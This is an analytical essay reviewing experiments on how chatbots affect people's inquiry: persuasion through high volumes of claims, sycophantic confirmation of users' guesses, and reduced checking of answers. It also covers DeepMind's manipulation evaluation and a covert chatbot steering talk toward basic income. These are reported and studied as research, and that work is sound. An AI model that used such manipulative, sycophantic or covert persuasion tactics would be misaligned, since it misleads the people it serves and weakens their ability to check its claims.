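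One part of the study shows how conversations could become harder to check without anyone intending it. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and had the chatbot send that one. With two open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points. The conversations also contained about one more claim each, and a slightly larger share of the claims were false, although the researchers selected replies only for their predicted effect on opinion.

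### Debaters against a slowed-down model

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four more experiments, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first, AI was more persuasive than ordinary members of the public, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. In the last, people who had talked with AI gave Save the Children about 15 pence more out of a £1 bonus than people who had talked with professional fundraisers.

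The second experiment is the most useful here. The researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Other participants talked with an AI that had to match the debaters' average message length and wait about a minute and a half before each reply.

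| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | about 3 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | about 4.5 | −4.1 points |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | — |

The debaters' claim counts in the table are calculated from the reported increase after coaching, about 1.6 claims or 54%. The coached debaters tied with the slowed-down AI, so the unrestricted model's advantage seems to depend on how much it can write and how fast.

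Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims matters most, and it predicted persuasiveness very well across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. But it doesn't explain everything in the table. Roughly tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 added 4.2 points of persuasion, yet the slowed-down AI, with 12 claims, was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, with 4.5. The debaters must have made up for having fewer facts in some other way, perhaps by choosing better ones.

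The density of claims doesn't explain the results either. Conversations with the unrestricted AI lasted about six and a half turns and contained around 1,900 words, with around two claims per hundred words. The slowed-down AI produced about 350 words, with more than three claims per hundred, but its messages were less persuasive.

### More reasons, or too many to check?

More claims may persuade people more because they give people more reasons. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, takes this view. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes his comment that if facts are what persuade people, this is "good news for human reasonableness". In *Language models are persuasive*, an essay on earlier studies, Stafford adds that people usually meet arguments from the other side too, especially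 during an election campaign.

The other answer is that people can't check claims as fast as the AI makes them. If checking one claim takes two minutes, a conversation with the coached debaters takes nine minutes to check and one with the unrestricted AI takes 75 minutes. The person might then accept a case they would have rejected after checking it properly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue against them.

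The experiment also made checking difficult. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could bring in AI-written text. A conversation ended automatically if either side was inactive for four minutes, so anyone who left to look something up had to return within that time.

More claims don't necessarily protect a dishonest persuader, however. Suppose a person has time to check five claims at random. If 30% of the claims are false, at least one of the five will be false more than 80% of the time, whether the conversation contained 12 claims or 37. A single important falsehood is much easier to hide among many claims, since five checks have a 42% chance of finding it among 12 claims but only a 14% chance among 37. So overload should help a mostly accurate persuader with one false claim more than a generally unreliable one, as long as people do a few spot checks.

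Several findings favour the view that claims persuade people by giving them reasons. People rated the unrestricted AI's arguments about 12 points stronger than those of the slowed-down version, and felt they had learned more from it by the same margin. The number of claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

The September 2026 follow-up is also consistent with this. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster. Among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (14% of its original size), while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 (5%). The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders', although very little of either remained.

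People also didn't act as if the unrestricted AI was wearing them out. They could leave after the second turn, but they stayed for as many turns as with the slowed-down AI and enjoyed the conversation more. The slowed-down AI's delays may explain part of the difference in enjoyment, since a 55-word reply took a minute and a half. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics. According to the 2025 study, people may not sustain such demanding conversations outside a survey. Anyone who gave up would be inquiring less without having changed their mind.

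The main evidence for overload is how people responded to inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had made things up (0.05). False claims can't be good reasons, so people were at least failing to filter out bad reasons.

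But people could also miss errors because they lack the relevant knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how many houses Britain built last year can't recognise a false figure even if it is the only one in the conversation. To attribute this failure to overload, researchers would need to show that people spot errors better when there are fewer claims.

Falsehoods don't seem to make AI more persuasive, either. In the 2025 study, telling one model to make information up didn't make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, after controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the number of false ones mattered. Models may produce falsehoods simply because they have to come up with so many facts.

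The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). This result fits both views, because people who know less have more to learn but are also less able to check. The researchers also say they can't tell from their data whether each claim adds a reason, whether more claims make it more likely that one will appeal to a particular person, or whether people just treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

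An experiment could separate these explanations by using only claims that fact-checkers had already confirmed. Some participants would read 12 claims and others 36. Half of each group would give their final opinion immediately. The other half would first get ten minutes to think and a tool for checking whether each claim was true. If the claims work as reasons, the 36 claims should keep their advantage over the 12 after the break. If they work by leaving people no time to object, the advantage should shrink, even though every claim is true. Another group could read the 12 claims padded to the length of the 36, to test whether people respond to length itself.

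Using false claims would be less informative. The break would weaken them under either explanation, because people would find out that they were false.

### Why argue with a machine?

People may also question a chatbot less because they see no point in doing so. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to another participant, and others knew they were talking to an AI. A language model wrote the replies in both groups and argued against the opinion each participant gave at the start.

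People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said it couldn't genuinely hold an opinion or that its position was effectively hard-coded.

The same kind of model wrote to both groups, so arguing with the "AI" should have taken no more effort than arguing with the "person". What differed was the benefit people expected. Tomaino suggests that changing someone's mind is satisfying, so people put less effort into arguing with a partner who seems unable to change. Three variations of the experiment support this explanation:

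- When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and its advantage diminished.
- The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner.
- When participants read a one-way message and couldn't reply at all, a message from an AI was no more persuasive than one from a person.

If this is right, a chatbot could discourage questions just by seeming unlikely to change its answer. The consultants would have seen less point in questioning GPT-4 each time it defended the same brand.

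Arguing less may not mean finding out less. An objection can test a claim if the person is willing to learn from the reply. But Tomaino treats arguing mainly as strengthening the opinion people already have, because each rebuttal makes them think of another reason for it. In that case, people who argue less with an AI may be giving the other side a fairer hearing. Counting the word "but" doesn't show whether someone is testing a claim or resisting it.

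Other studies disagree about whether people are more receptive to arguments they think come from AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, who reached the same result as Tomaino but explain it differently. They found that people were more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved in a debate became more critical of the arguments.

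The subject may explain some of this. Few people care much about when to exercise, so they may give up an argument about it more readily than one about a conspiracy theory they believe. People who suspect that a supposed human is really an AI may also feel deceived, whereas Tomaino's participants in the AI group knew from the start that they were talking to an AI.

This research also complicates the comparison between the debaters and the slowed-down AI. Participants in that experiment didn't know whether their partner was human, and they rated the slowed-down version as 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one. If people argue more with a partner who seems human, the slowed-down AI may have lost some of its persuasiveness because it seemed more human, rather than because it had fewer facts.

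### Advice that comes with reasons

People often ask a chatbot for its reasons to judge whether its advice is sound. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on whether written reasons help. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened real submissions to a social impact challenge run through MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that supports social entrepreneurs. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each submission, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

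AI recommendations given without a rationale brought evaluators' decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that adding a rationale made evaluators follow the advice more often without improving their decisions. Evaluators were also more likely to defer to an incorrect recommendation when it came with an explanation, according to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*.

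Unlike the consultants, these evaluators didn't have to ask for reasons or struggle through pages of them, so the result is poor evidence that AI makes inquiry harder. It fits better with the idea that AI offers an easy substitute for inquiry, so that people feel sure enough without looking for themselves. It also somewhat supports the idea that people treat the presence of reasons as a sign of a strong case, since evaluators who had weighed the rationales carefully should have rejected more of the bad ones.

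Weighing the AI's explanations carefully may have been hard work, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* points out that in earlier experiments with difficult tasks, the explanation was often as hard to understand as the task. A person who has to read a whole business proposal to check a paragraph about it saves no effort by having the paragraph. With easy tasks, people could do the work just as easily without the explanation.

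*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence by tracking people's eye movements while they considered AI advice on hospital shifts. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. The researchers took this as a sign that the explanation was replacing independent checking. Participants said they valued the explanations but were no more confident in their decisions. They also accepted about as much of the advice with explanations as without them, so a study that recorded only their decisions would have found no effect.

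## Cheap answers and the decision to check

An easy answer can reduce inquiry without making inquiry any harder. If a person can find out from a chatbot in five seconds whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, spending ten minutes comparing web pages seems less worthwhile, because it would only improve on an answer they already have.

This has two possible explanations. If the quick answer is simply a good substitute, people have less to gain from looking further, and they should return to their old habits whenever the chatbot is unavailable. But if quick answers change how much effort feels normal, slow work should still feel harder after the chatbot is gone.

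### Taking the help away

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans, in which they gave people a chatbot and then removed it. In the first experiment, everyone got 15 fraction problems, the hardest of which looked like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on the answers.

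The second experiment repeated this with 14 problems, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows what people did on the final three questions, when nobody had help.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
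| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that test without knowing fractions. As a result, the researchers dropped 41 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone on easy fractions beforehand and used those scores instead. The gap in solving shrank, and the gap in skipping became too small to distinguish from chance.

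How often people skipped problems seems to depend on how they had used GPT-5. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used it. Those who asked for answers later skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints and 7% for the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the easy fractions, so those who asked for answers weren't obviously weaker or lazier to begin with. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for answers might have lost interest anyway.

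Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers reset people's sense of how long a task should take. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of, which would make trying seem less worthwhile. A simpler explanation is that the control group benefited from practice. They had worked through a dozen problems by hand and seen the solutions to those they got wrong, so the last three may have been easier for them. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading experiment, where people had answered only five questions before the test. But that experiment's result is based on roughly 20 skipped questions in one group and two or three in the other.

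These experiments give some support to the idea that getting answers easily makes later effort less attractive, at least for a few minutes. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts until the next day. The effect is also on work done without AI, whereas most people who look into a public question can keep using their chatbot. It would matter most for the parts of inquiry that people still have to do themselves, such as deciding whether to believe what the chatbot wrote.

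### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People usually start looking for an answer because they notice that they don't know it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice interferes with this noticing. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could decline to answer any question. Some could also ask an AI model, which got nearly all of the questions wrong.

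In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions and people with it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the three experiments that scored the answers, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% right and people with it got 9.2%. Some people with AI must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one.

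Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the fourth experiment, some people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder on every question. Those without AI declined 41% of the questions, and those with it declined 8%. Those with AI asked for its advice less often and got more answers right than when no money was at stake. When the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, people declined 7% of the questions with money at stake and 1% without.

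Declining to answer isn't inquiry, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere. The confidence ratings are more useful for the hypothesis. In one experiment, when no money was at stake, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. If those ratings are treated as probabilities of being right, a source that was right 95% of the time would have seemed to offer a 65-point improvement to the first group and only a 19-point improvement to the second. People in the second group would mistakenly see much less reason to check.

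The researchers deliberately created the worst case by using bad advice, because trusting good advice is sensible and wouldn't have shown that people were failing to notice their own ignorance. They also tried newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were often right on these questions, though all failed on the hardest. If a chatbot is nearly always right, people say "I don't know" less often mostly because more of them know the answer.

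### Who checks

*The Decision to Verify* did record what people looked at. It gave 199 people six factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, in a random pattern.

Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 opened none, and the other 54 checked some answers and not others. Whether an answer was correct made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. People did visit more web pages when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot, but they were poor judges of this, and the same suspicion led them to reject correct answers.

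People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check with an outside source and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. But the researchers measured trust at the end, so people's earlier checking may have affected their trust. A person who catches a chatbot in three mistakes will probably report less trust in it. People also had to install tracking software to take part, and most people invited gave up at that point, so the sample may include unusually patient people.

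Because some people check habitually and others never check, any chatbot could have only a limited effect on whether people verify an answer they have already received. Over a short period, a change in tone or length would mainly affect the 54 people in between. Half the participants got a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. This tone made them agree more often with its wrong answers, though they checked about as much as everyone else.

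Making sources easy to reach also had little effect. The chatbot gave links with its answers, but those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened.

### Checking with a chatbot that agrees

Many people check an idea by asking a chatbot about it. This is harder when the chatbot defends its own suggestions. A sycophantic chatbot, which goes along with the user's suggestions, can make checking easy but worthless.

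*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this could mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose someone sees 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind it. They think the rule is 60% likely to be "even numbers that go up by two" and 40% likely to be "any even numbers". They mention the first guess, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. If such a sequence is ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second, their confidence in the first rule rises from 60% to 94% by Bayes' rule. Another example of the same kind raises it to 99%.

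But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the guess would have offered these whichever rule was true, so they are no evidence for the guess. The person should have stayed at 60%. If the chatbot had picked even numbers at random, it might have offered 14-2-90, which would have ruled out the first guess. Batista and Griffiths show that the average belief in each rule across many such people ends up where it started, while each person becomes surer of the rule they suggested.

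They then tried the game on 557 people, using GPT-5.1. The real rule was "any even numbers". Over three rounds, each person saw a sequence, stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right. The researchers varied only the instructions to the chatbot.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
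| Examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Examples that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 with no special instructions had almost the same effect as when it was told to confirm people's guesses. Flattery doesn't seem to be the main problem, since a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise them, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The choice of examples made more difference. People who saw random even numbers were far more likely to find the rule, and those who didn't find it generally had good reason to doubt their guess.

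Sixteen per cent of the people who saw random numbers never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses were confirmed, so the two groups aren't perfectly comparable. The game is also abstract, and most people don't much mind being wrong about number sequences. Still, these people were inquiring. They tested a guess three times, and a record of their activity would look just like that of someone learning. Batista and Griffiths didn't measure whether the extra confidence made people less willing to keep looking, but the decision rule suggests that it would.

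Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call a possible result "belief offloading". Cognitive offloading is using something outside your head to save mental work, like keeping passwords in a file. In belief offloading, a person relies on an AI to form or maintain a belief. They set three conditions: the person holds the belief partly because of what the AI wrote, acts on it, and continues to think and act in line with it. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to shop, goes to an upmarket supermarket on its advice, keeps shopping there, and gradually comes to identify with its customers.

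Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that fluent answers make evaluation optional and produce "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Both papers are conceptual, so neither measures how often this happens. Belief offloading, as Guingrich and colleagues define it, also doesn't require a person to inquire less. Someone who learned of a drug interaction from a chatbot, confirmed it with a pharmacist and has avoided the combination since could meet all three conditions of their definition.

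### The case that models make inquiry cheaper

The results so far look bad for chatbots, but most of these experiments deliberately used wrong or unhelpful answers. The opposing case starts with what happens when people use ordinary chatbots to find things out.

The best test is AISI's *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,147 people in Britain were asked to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Before and after, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics.

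Doing research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, and the search engine users took 20. In a second trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned.

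That last result is reassuring after the number game. The results may differ because the AISI participants had specific claims to look into, which gives a chatbot less control over what they see than an open-ended guess does.

A saving of two minutes in 20 is modest, and in *Search or Chat?* people spent longer with the chatbot. But Luettgau and colleagues compared search engines with models that mostly couldn't search the web, and search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so the comparison is already dated. They also told everyone to do research, so the trial measures how well inquiry works once people have started, and can't show whether quick answers lead more people to start or fewer to continue. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, recommends checking other sources where possible, but the trial doesn't show how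 many chatbot users would.

The same researchers surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look up something relevant to their vote. Some of these people would otherwise have used a search engine. But if even a few of them wouldn't have looked at all, chatbots led to some inquiry that would previously have taken too much effort.

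Better evidence of new inquiry comes from the social network X, where anyone can reply to a post and ask the built-in chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected a tenth of the requests to Grok that used phrases like "is this true" in January and February 2026. That sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies a total of nearly half a million in two months.

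Wack and Warren compared Grok with Community Notes, which lets X's users write and rate corrections to one another's posts. Of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, only 968 displayed a note. Grok typically answered within seconds. When it gave a clear verdict, it rated 51% of the posts true. Community Notes can't help someone who doubts a true post, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading.

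An AI classifier classed about a quarter of these requests as something other than sincere questions, such as jokes or jabs at the person who wrote the post. That still leaves a very large number of people asking whether something is true, when most of them would once have scrolled on or perhaps argued.

Wack and Warren also cite an earlier comparison on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker about as often (58% of the time) as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59%).

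Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. People can now get an answer with almost no effort, but checking it often means starting from nothing. These easy answers may also displace better ones. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people used Community Notes less after Grok and Perplexity arrived on X, though other changes at the company could explain the decline.

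AI fact-checks may not leave people better informed. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an early model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but seeing its verdicts didn't make readers better at telling true headlines from false ones. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received replies tailored to them moved closer to the truth than a control group did. The tailored replies gave reasons as well as verdicts, which may be why they worked better, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

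Chatbots can also make verification easier. *The Decision to Verify* describes a 2024 experiment in which people checked claims faster with a chatbot than by reading Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately overall, but did worse when the chatbot's explanation was wrong. The paper also cites a study of medical questions in which people with access to AI checked less and got more answers wrong than people without it.

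### When searching makes things worse

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that checking can backfire, contrary to the assumption so far that it is good for people. In the study, Americans judged whether popular news articles were true, usually within two or three days of publication, and professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. Some participants were encouraged to search online before deciding.

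In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false or misleading article, an increase of about a fifth. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to calling it false. Repeating this with the same articles three to six months later gave almost the same result, as did an experiment on stories about Covid-19.

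In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded the Google results people saw. The harm was concentrated among those whose results included low-quality sites. False stories often use distinctive phrases that respectable outlets never print, and unreliable sites copy stories from each other. A search for one of those phrases therefore returns several pages that seem to confirm the story and few that deny it, which researchers call a data void.

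Other searches have had better results. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after looking into them online, and the search engine users in the AISI trial became better informed. People have argued about immigration and climate change for decades, so there is plenty of good material to find, whereas the only people who have written about a false story from yesterday may be those who believe it.

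A chatbot that searches the web could fall into the same void, only faster, or it could detect that its sources are all copies of one another. *The Decision to Verify* gives weak evidence for the second possibility. People who tended to consult other AI tools gave more accurate answers, while visiting ordinary web pages made no difference. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used AI tools more than usual, so people who consult several tools may just be more accurate to begin with.

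### First answers and second looks

Whether models increase or reduce inquiry depends on what counts as inquiry. Getting a first answer takes much less effort with a model, so more people are likely to get one. Models also reduce what people expect to gain from a second look, so people who have an answer are less likely to check it.

The earlier example, where stakes ranged evenly from 0 to 20, shows how these effects could combine. Without looking, people are right 60% of the time. A slow search costs 1.5 and makes them right 90% of the time, so 75% of them search. Suppose people can now try a chatbot before anything else, and it costs 0.2 to ask and is right 80% of the time. The 95% of people with a stake above 1 ask it. But a slow search now adds only 10 percentage points of accuracy, so it is worth doing only for the 25% with a stake above 15.

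| Situation | Share who look at all | Share who go beyond a first answer from the chatbot | Share who end up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 75% | — | 82.5% |
| Chatbot right 80% of the time | 95% | 25% | 81.5% |
| Chatbot right 65% of the time, but people think it is 80% | 95% | 25% | 71% |
| Chatbot right 80% of the time, and checking also costs 0.2 | 95% | 90% | 88% |

In the second row, more people look than before, but slow searching falls by two thirds. This saves people a lot of effort and lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. In the third row, people behave in exactly the same way, so counting searches would not distinguish the two cases, but they have overestimated the chatbot and are much worse off.

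Chatbots probably help most with questions people used to ignore, where any answer replaces a guess, as with most of the posts on X. If a chatbot is less reliable than it seems, it probably does the most harm where people used to look carefully and now stop early, perhaps over a diagnosis or a contract. The experiments with film questions suggest that people can badly overrate a chatbot, although those experiments were designed to produce that result.

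The last row is the most hopeful, and asking a second chatbot already takes almost no effort. But it applies only if the check catches the first chatbot's mistakes, and models trained on much the same text can have the same gaps. Marcoccia and colleagues asked models from three companies their hardest film question, about the vehicle a character drives, and all three got it wrong.

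## Why belief-change evaluations would miss the effect

Someone who decides not to check a chatbot's answer would probably express the same opinion before and after that decision. A belief-change evaluation records only the opinion, usually as a rating from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. To isolate the model's effect, researchers subtract the change in a control group that talks about something else or reads.

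Rating beliefs twice works well for measuring the effect of arguments. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, and people give the second rating before anything else can influence them. But if a chatbot affects whether people look further, its effect depends on what they do after the second rating.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is one of the most thorough evaluations of this kind. Its nine experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people about public policy, finance and health.

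Participants first rated, for example, how strongly they supported a policy or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then talked with Gemini, which was instructed to promote one option using manipulative tactics. For another third, Gemini was instructed to promote one option without deceiving anyone or making things up. These conversations lasted at least five exchanges. The remaining participants turned over cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then gave a second rating and received two offers that tested whether they would act on it.

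| Subject | Offer that cost no money | Offer that cost money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaigning organisation |
| Finance | Discuss the chosen investments with a professional adviser | Stake a bonus on the chosen investments |
| Health | Consult a health adviser about the chosen supplement | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

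Gemini outperformed the cards most clearly in finance and least clearly in health, where Gemini without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country is a poor guide to results in another.

The researchers also had a language model look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the researchers instructed it to use manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's views and actions on policy. People changed their views less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other people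 or made participants doubt their environment. No cue was reliably related to what people did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure how often a model uses manipulation separately from how well the manipulation works.

Making people doubt their environment resembles lowering what they expect to gain from looking, which is one of the levers in the decision rule. But none of the eight cues covers vagueness, long-windedness or burying the relevant fact, so a model instructed to put people off a subject by boring them could score zero.

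When the subject was health, participants found Gemini more repetitive than on the other subjects, and less engaging, helpful and knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety guardrails may have made those conversations less dynamic. In their results, a dull conversation that changes few minds counts as a low level of manipulation. That is reasonable if the concern is persuasion, but the same dullness might discourage someone at home from finding out more about a supplement.

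### An immediate reading of zero

Suppose researchers tested a chatbot that makes a subject tiresome and so triples the cost of looking into a true claim, as in the earlier worked example. The chatbot offers no arguments, so people rate their confidence in the claim at 60 out of 100 both before and after the conversation. A control group that talks about travel gives the same ratings, so the measured effect is zero.

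Over the next few months, average belief rises to 79% in the control group but only to 66% among those who talked with the tiresome chatbot. The entire 13-point difference appears after the evaluation ends. DeepMind's scoring would also have missed it, because it counts people who move towards the promoted side, and nobody had moved by then.

Asking people again later would reveal the difference for this claim, but averaging over many claims could hide it. If 60% of the claims are true, as before, making inquiry harder lowers average belief in the true claims and raises it in the false ones, leaving the average across all claims at 60%. People make far more mistakes when inquiry is harder, but researchers would have to score their answers against the truth to notice. They can do that for factual claims but not for questions like whether governments should pay everyone a basic income.

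### Opinions and actions

Measuring stated views also misses some effects that appear quickly. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a survey of about 4,000 Americans, some of whom had up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their own finances with an AI assistant. The assistant generally advised them to spend less. The conversations changed how their expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. But their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economics stayed largely the same, so a test of what they understood would have found very little.

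*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found a similar gap with real petitions. In its first experiment, how much each of 15 combinations of model and conversation type changed attitudes was unrelated to how many signatures it produced (a correlation of 0.05). In the second, telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

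The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. An existing supporter who signs may give the same rating before and after the conversation. Ratings could just as easily miss someone who loses interest in reading about the subject. The petition experiments didn't measure reading, though the paper names news consumption as a behaviour for future studies to examine.

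What people say can also exaggerate an effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with either an AI or a human adviser. Those who talked to the AI rated their adviser as more convincing and trustworthy than those who talked to a human did. But donations didn't differ between the two groups, or between either group and people who had received no advice.

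DeepMind's two offers avoid part of this problem because they test what people do. But in finance and health, Akbulut and colleagues counted a person who asked to see a professional adviser as successfully influenced, treating the request as a commitment to the option the person had chosen. Consulting an adviser is also one of the best ways to find out whether that option is good. A model that talked people out of getting a second opinion would have looked less manipulative on this measure.

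### A captive audience

In most evaluations, researchers pay participants to attend to the material, so participants don't make that choice themselves. In its policy experiments, DeepMind also barred people from leaving the browser window. The researchers had invented the organisations that people could donate to, and anyone who searched for one would have discovered this. The funds and supplements were invented too, so there was little to find. These precautions were sensible, but they meant that participants could check very little, whatever Gemini wrote.

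Velez and colleagues gave participants more freedom in their eight-week field experiment with registered voters. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, but they chose the subjects. In the covert group, the chatbot could bring up universal basic income at most once per conversation, and only when the participant was already discussing a related topic, such as jobs or money.

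Such openings were rarer than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

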